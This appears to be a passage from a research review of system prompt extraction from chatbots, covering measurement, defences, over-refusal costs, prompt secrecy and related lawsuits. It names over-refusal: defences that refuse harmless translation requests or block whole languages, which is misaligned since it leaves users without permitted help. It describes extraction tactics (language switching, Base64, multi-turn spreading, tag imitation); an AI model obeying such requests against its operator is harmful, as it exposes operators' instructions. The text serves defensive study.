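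The researchers accept much of this in their limitations section. They write that most of the recovered prompts are descriptions, that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy where no prompt is public, and that they checked absolute accuracy only in the controlled tests. But in the abstract they claim "full or near-complete system prompt recovery". The 100 per cent figure shows only that all 41 models produced fairly stable descriptions of themselves.

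### Scoring a text against the true prompt

Even when the true prompt is known, the quality of an extraction is hard to measure. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* criticises scores that count shared words, and gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that keeps nearly all the words but tells the agent to refuse each step scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure based on the longest common subsequence. A faithful version in different words and with formatting tags scores 27. The version with the refusals would also count as a successful extraction by the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, because that measure ignores added words.

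The researchers propose to compare the meaning of whole texts instead, and to add three further measures:

- Structural keyword matching: a language model lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as roles, tool names and constraints, and the score is the share of them that the extraction contains.
- Functionality: the same model runs with the true prompt and then with the extracted one, and the score is how similar its answers or actions are.
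- Adversarial utility: the score is how much the extracted prompt raises the success rate of a later attack.

Checking an extraction for keywords from the true prompt catches failures that measuring similarity of meaning misses. One extraction from a phone-operating agent scored 74 out of 100 for similarity to the true prompt but contained none of its keywords. The study and *Just Ask* use different similarity models, so this score can't be compared with a threshold of 0.7, but it shows that a nearly useless text can appear close in meaning to the true prompt.

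The keyword score doesn't penalise additions. In one test, the true prompt was for a warehouse bot with three functions and a rule for when stock fell below ten units. The extraction included all of this and got a perfect keyword score, even though it added instructions to consider supplier reliability, seasonality and regulatory compliance, which weren't in the true prompt.

Adversarial utility is harder to interpret. Without an extracted prompt, a test attack on GPT-4o succeeded 13 per cent of the time. With prompts from the weakest extraction method, it succeeded 41 per cent of the time, even though those prompts contained, on average, less than 1 per cent of the keywords. The researchers also worded the attack differently when they included an extracted prompt, which may account for part of the gain.

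An outsider who doesn't know the true prompt could adapt the functionality measure by comparing the real service with a copy that runs on the extracted text. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to identify which model a service used. They gave their guess at the prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers were most like the service's. This identified the correct model for 72 per cent of 60 test services. The comparison works best on behavior that a generic assistant wouldn't show. In the tests on agents, those running on poor extractions often produced similar-sounding text but seldom took the same actions.

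## Defences, and whether a prompt should be secret

An operator who wants to keep a prompt from users can reduce the chance of a leak, u(1 − c)(1 − f). Training can raise c, the chance that the model keeps the prompt confidential, and filters can raise f, the chance of stopping a leak the model would otherwise make. Lowering u, the chance that the model understands the request and can write the answer, would also prevent leaks, but it would make the model worse for everyone who uses the language of the request. The operator can also rewrite the prompt so that less of it is worth extracting.

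Attackers can choose which language to use, which limits what a repair in one language can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers and no filter, that the chance of a leak is 0.63 in Javanese and 0.50 in English. If the developer improves the model until the chance in Javanese is 0.45, an attacker can switch to English, so the attacker's best chance falls only from 0.63 to 0.50. Further work on Javanese won't lower it any more.

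### Safety tuning in more languages

The most direct remedy for weak refusals in a language is to train the model on more examples in that language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* found that models with safety training only in English remained unsafe in other languages. But a developer may not need many examples. Aziz and colleagues used 64 per language to widen the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests by about 20 points. Their method changes the model's activations as it runs, so an operator who only rents access to a model can't use it.

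The main drawback is that native speakers have to write the examples or correct translated ones. A model trained on the mistranslated prompt about warming a car, for instance, would learn to refuse a harmless question.

To protect the lamp shop's prompt, a developer would have to add Javanese conversations to the training data in which a user asks for confidential instructions and the model declines, because examples of harmful requests would do little to protect it. The training data would also need conversations in which a customer asks an ordinary question about the shop's rules and gets an answer, or the model might learn to avoid the subject.

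### Ranking the operator's instructions first

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, addresses confidentiality more directly. *Just Ask* gives their order of priority as system, then user, then tool. In a training example, the lamp shop's system prompt might cap discounts at 10 per cent while a customer claims the limit is now 50. The training rewards the model for keeping to 10. In other examples, the customer asks for a shorter answer, which doesn't conflict with the system prompt, and the training rewards the model for complying.

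Current models differ widely in how well they have learned this hierarchy. In tests by Moon and colleagues, average compliance with an English system prompt was only about half, but GPT-5's was nearly complete in every language. A strong hierarchy can therefore hold across languages, at least in the six they tested. Such training may also partly explain why 50 models kept their codes secret throughout the campaign by Serpa and colleagues.

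The instruction hierarchy works only if the model detects a conflict and correctly identifies who wrote each instruction. A request to reformat or translate a text can hide the conflict, and text that imitates a trusted style can mislead the model about who wrote it. Training the hierarchy too strictly may also make a model ignore harmless requests, such as one for an answer in Tagalog, just because the operator wrote the prompt in English.

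### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

Most operators can't retrain a model, so they add a sentence to the prompt forbidding the model to reveal the prompt. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* describes such instructions as an effective defence. Zhang and colleagues call them inadequate, because Bing Chat and Claude revealed prompts that their developers had meant to keep secret.

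*Just Ask* tested two defensive instructions on four models with known prompts. The simple one was one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The longer one, of about 2,500 characters, listed the types of attack, including translation, encoded requests, requests for other formats and claims of authority. It told the model to give a fixed refusal if it detected any of them. The scores measure how similar in meaning the extracted text was to the true prompt, so lower is better for the operator.

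| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | List of attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average score by 6.0 per cent, and the list of attacks reduced it by 18.4 per cent. With the simple instruction, Grok accounted for nearly two thirds of the reduction and Claude's score rose slightly, although a change that small may be due to chance.

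These percentages are hard to convert into an amount of leaked text, because a score of 0.587 does not mean that 58.7 per cent of the prompt leaked. The test prompts came from the models' own self-descriptions, so a model that kept its prompt secret but described itself in general terms could still get a high score. The instructions may therefore have protected the exact wording better than the percentages suggest.

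That could explain part of the disagreement with *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, which measured the extraction of exact prompts. The attackers also differed, since that study used a fixed set of handwritten requests, whereas the agent in *Just Ask* chose each request based on what had worked so far. An instruction that stops a fixed set of requests may not stop an attacker who keeps adapting. The results of Serpa and colleagues are consistent with this, since about 300 models revealed their codes despite such an instruction.

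*Just Ask* calls the 18.4 per cent reduction the practical upper bound for protection by instructions when the operator can't access the model's internals. A test of two instructions on four models can't establish an upper bound, because somebody may write a better instruction.

### Checking the request before the model answers

A separate check can screen each request before the model reads it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a system called AdvGuard, whose first stage is a classifier that judges each request on its own. It looks for explicit attempts, which ask for the instructions, and implicit ones, which get the model to complete or repeat a text containing them. The researchers expect this stage to be fast and to work on naive attempts. It isn't enough against an attacker who spreads the attempt over many harmless-looking messages,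 as the agent in *Just Ask* did over 11 turns with GPT-5.2-codex. *Just Ask* therefore calls for checks that follow a whole sequence of requests.

A check trained mainly on English may miss a request in Javanese or Base64 that it would catch in English. The operator can have a model translate or decode each request first and then apply the English check to the result. This adds at least one step of computing to every request, including harmless ones.

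In Li and colleagues' experiment on leaks of personal data, such a check stopped every leak through English requests but missed some through Swahili, probably in part because the small model translated Swahili badly. A better translator would help there. To catch encoded text, the check needs the rule for decoding it, which Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard probably lacked in most cases. An operator could refuse anything that looks encoded, but programmers have many legitimate reasons to send Base64.

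Some leaks begin with ordinary questions. *PromptKeeper* (2024) tests a defence on prompts that include 79 from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. It distinguishes 16 hostile requests from regular ones in which a user asks the chatbot to describe itself or explain how it can help. Honest answers to the regular requests contain parts of the prompt, because a prompt usually describes the chatbot's role and limits. No check on requests can stop this without also blocking new users who want to know what the chatbot does.

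Zhang and colleagues expect classifiers to make extraction harder, but also expect an attacker with enough resources to get around them, as happens with other machine learning systems.

### Comparing the meaning of the reply

Translating replies back into English would not fully fix the filter that looks for runs of words shared with the prompt, because the translation rarely restores the original wording.

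A filter can compare meaning instead, with the kind of similarity score that *Just Ask* used. If the language model that calculates the score has learned several languages well, it gives a sentence and its translation a high score. The filter then blocks a reply when:

similarity(prompt, reply) > t

The threshold t, which the operator chooses, is difficult to set. Even generic self-descriptions can get high scores, so a low threshold would block many of them, while a high one would let through a reply that reveals a single important rule from a long prompt.

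The operator could compare each sentence of the reply with each sentence of the prompt, which would catch a reply that reveals a single rule. But this could also block ordinary answers, because the assistant often has to tell customers what the rules are. When a customer asks for 15 per cent off, the honest reply is that the shop gives at most 10, which means nearly the same as the sentence in the prompt. The filter would have to let the assistant state the rule to a customer who needs it and still block a list of all the rules.

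A language model acting as the filter could make that distinction better than a similarity score. In SEA-SafeguardBench, GPT-4o recognised harmful content in Southeast Asian languages nearly as well as in English, but recognising a leaked prompt is a different task. Filtering this way would also require a second call to a large model for every reply.

A random marker in the prompt is a simpler way to detect leaks. Translation leaves the marker unchanged, so a simple search finds it in a Javanese reply as easily as in an English one. This only works if the model copies the marker along with the rest, and the search will probably fail if an attacker asks for a summary or for the text in Base64.

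### Prompts that reveal less

An operator can make a leak less harmful by replacing the prompt with one that makes the model behave the same way but contains less of value. *PSM* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which a language model searches for a version of the prompt that leaks as little as possible while staying above a set level of usefulness. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model could use it.

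ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further by replacing the prompt with one that doesn't have to correspond to any text. *Just Ask* explains that the method starts from the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model and adjusts them until the model responds to a set of typical questions much as it would with the original prompt. A model that repeats the replacement therefore won't reproduce the operator's wording.

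*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of obfuscation on a prompt that told the model to talk like a pirate. On average, 15.5 of 105 attacks extracted the ordinary prompt exactly and 27.25 extracted it approximately. When the prompt was obfuscated, a request that had previously produced the whole instruction produced only brief role-play that left out the critical parts. One apparent leak was a coincidence, since it merely contained the word "poetic". The study concludes that obfuscation greatly reduces the risk. However, a speaking style is easier to replace with an obfuscated version than 20 pages of business rules.

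ProxyPrompt requires access to the model's weights and a way to feed the model lists of numbers in place of text. Commercial services accept system prompts only as text, so their providers would have to build in support for the method. Such a prompt would also be hard to maintain, because nobody can read it to check, for example, what it says about discounts, and operators would have to rerun the optimisation every time they changed a policy.

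Replacing the prompt with a rewritten version hides the original wording but not its effects. If the assistant still refuses every discount above 10 per cent, a patient customer can find the limit by haggling in any language. A rewritten prompt that concealed the rule completely would no longer enforce it.

### The cost to people who ask harmless questions

Most people who write to a chatbot in Javanese or Tagalog do so because they speak it. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests in one of these languages, and ten are attempts to extract the prompt (the numbers are invented). The table compares a filter that works well in that language, a filter that works poorly in it, and a rule that blocks every request in it.

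| Policy | Attempts stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless share of what it stopped, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter, wrong about 1 per cent of harmless requests | 9 | 100 | 92 |
| Poor filter, wrong about 5 per cent | 6 | 500 | 99 |
| Block the language | 10 | 9,990 | 99.9 |

Even with the good filter, most blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Blocking the language does little to stop the ten attackers, because they can switch to English. Switching may not hurt their chances, since Moon and colleagues found English the most effective language for overriding an English system prompt.

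Published averages can hide this burden. Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If one request in a thousand were in Javanese, blocking all of them would add only 0.1 points to such an average. An operator would notice the problem only by measuring wrongful refusals separately for each language.

Refusal rates for harmless requests are easier to find for encodings than for languages. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that look-alike letters raised this rate in all four models they tested, to as much as 99 per cent for Llama. The Javanese figures from MultiJail and IndoSafety measure how often models gave unsafe answers, not how often they refused harmless questions.

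The longer defensive instruction in *Just Ask* can unintentionally disadvantage people who speak other languages. It lists translation into other languages as a sign of an attack and prescribes the same fixed refusal for every sign on the list. A customer who asks the lamp shop's assistant to repeat its answer in Tagalog could therefore get that refusal. The test scores measure only extraction, so they don't count harmless requests that the assistant wrongly refuses.

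### The argument for keeping prompts secret

Companies defend secrecy mainly on commercial grounds. A prompt can take months of trial and error to write, and a rival who copies it gets the result without that work. *PSM* notes that people trade prompts in online marketplaces, so at least some have a price. A competitor would gain nothing from copying instructions to be polite, but might gain a good deal from a medical assistant's prompt with worked examples. The lamp shop would also lose money if customers learned that they could always get 10 per cent off by insisting.

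The other argument concerns security. *Just Ask* describes extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks, because a prompt shows which exceptions the model allows. An attacker who learns that a model gives detailed answers in an "educational context" can claim to be a teacher. In a real case, HiddenLayer's researchers learned from Cursor's leaked prompt which tags to imitate. It is less clear how much a prompt helps in general, because the test attacks on GPT-4o worked better even with extracted prompts that contained almost none of the true keywords.

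In response to the security argument, OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage advises operators to build their applications so that no credential or access rule depends on a hidden prompt. At the lamp shop, the software that runs the stock lookup should hold the database password, so the model never reads it. The checkout should reject any discount above 10 per cent, even if the assistant has promised it. The stock lookup should not return the purchase price, since the assistant doesn't need it to tell a customer whether the lamp is available. A leak in any language would then reveal the shop's policies without giving anyone access to its systems.

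This advice is sound even for someone who thinks prompts deserve protection, because it doesn't depend on how good the other defences are. *Just Ask* similarly tells defenders to treat prompts as effectively public, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not secrets". Both claims concern what operators can achieve. A business may still reasonably try to keep a recipe confidential when a determined rival could work it out, as long as nothing dangerous happens if the attempt fails.

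### Publishing the rules

Users have an interest in knowing the instructions that shape what a chatbot tells them, especially rules directed at the users themselves. They would want to know, for example, that Snap ordered its chatbot not to admit that its friendship was a pretence. The instructions behind a widely used chatbot can also affect public debate, as Grok's did in July 2025. Most participants in the user study that RC Trust describes wanted more transparency. A company that publishes its prompt also avoids leaks, which Willison remarked that secrecy only makes more embarrassing.

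Several developers have published at least some of their prompts. xAI posts Grok's on GitHub, and Grok repeats its instructions to anyone who asks, which *Just Ask* regards as deliberate. Anthropic had published a version of Claude 3's prompt by March 2024. The prompts of two programming tools, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are in their open source code. Other products, including Cursor's command-line agent, Perplexity's Sonar and GitHub's Copilot CLI, are closed, according to *Just Ask*. Claude Code falls in between, because people can recover its prompts from the installed program, and it revealed its 6,973-token main prompt when the researchers asked.

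A published prompt may not be the one in use. The version of Claude 3's prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison was probably out of date within days. An outsider who extracts the current prompt can check it against the published one. Extraction therefore serves the public even when a developer publishes its prompt, which is a reason not to treat every attempt as an attack.

A company could publish the rules about how its chatbot treats users and keep its worked examples or supplier policies private. The lamp shop's customers have a fair claim to know whether the assistant has been instructed to steer them towards expensive lamps, but a much weaker claim to know the shop's lowest price.

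### What courts have said

The legal status of prompt extraction remains mostly undecided. The leading case began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers medical questions for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts. The complaint alleged a series of cyberattacks aimed at OpenEvidence's system prompt. The requests it quotes were in English. Some mixed a question about a drug with a request for the prompt, and one disguised the word "prompt" by replacing a letter with a digit.

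The complaint alleged computer fraud and breach of contract, but lawyers were most interested in its trade secrets claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and others can't readily ascertain it by proper means. OpenEvidence called its prompt a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset".

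Pathway Medical responded in June with its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra, the company argued that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway accessed anything nonpublic, and that questioning a chatbot through its public interface was lawful reverse engineering. Taking apart a legitimately obtained product to see how it works is normally proper, so this defence would defeat the claim if a court accepted the comparison.

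No court decided whether it should. Doximity, an online network for doctors that OpenEvidence was suing separately, bought Pathway that summer, and OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025. It withdrew without prejudice, so it could sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence settled a third suit about a week later, which had accused Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to get information from its product.

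Of the three cases, only the Doximity case produced a substantial ruling. By then the trade-secret theory was apparently no longer part of the case. Doximity's *1Q27 Earnings Call 10Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors that gives one party's account, lists four claims in the amended complaint: computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed. At that stage a court considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone acted unlawfully.

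The case got no further before the court paused it for mediation in June 2026, and on 15 October the companies told the judge they had a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Hughes (2026) confirmed the settlement five days later in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

The surviving claims concern how someone got access and what terms they had accepted, and they don't obviously require the prompt to be secret. Clear terms of use may therefore give an operator more legal protection than arguing that its prompt is a trade secret.

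Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, consider it unsettled whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. They point out that courts usually protect a product's hidden workings much more than what it shows its users. A system prompt is hidden, but the product may display it when a user asks. Companies can compare the prompt to source code, which Gershenson and Pope note can remain a trade secret after the compiled program goes on sale. The comparison is imperfect because recovering source code usually takes skill and effort, while some chatbots have recited their prompts in reply to a single sentence.

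The requirement to take reasonable measures gives operators a legal reason to use defences that barely work. In *Just Ask*, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average score by only 6.0 per cent, but a company that omitted such an instruction would find it harder to argue that it had tried to keep the prompt secret.
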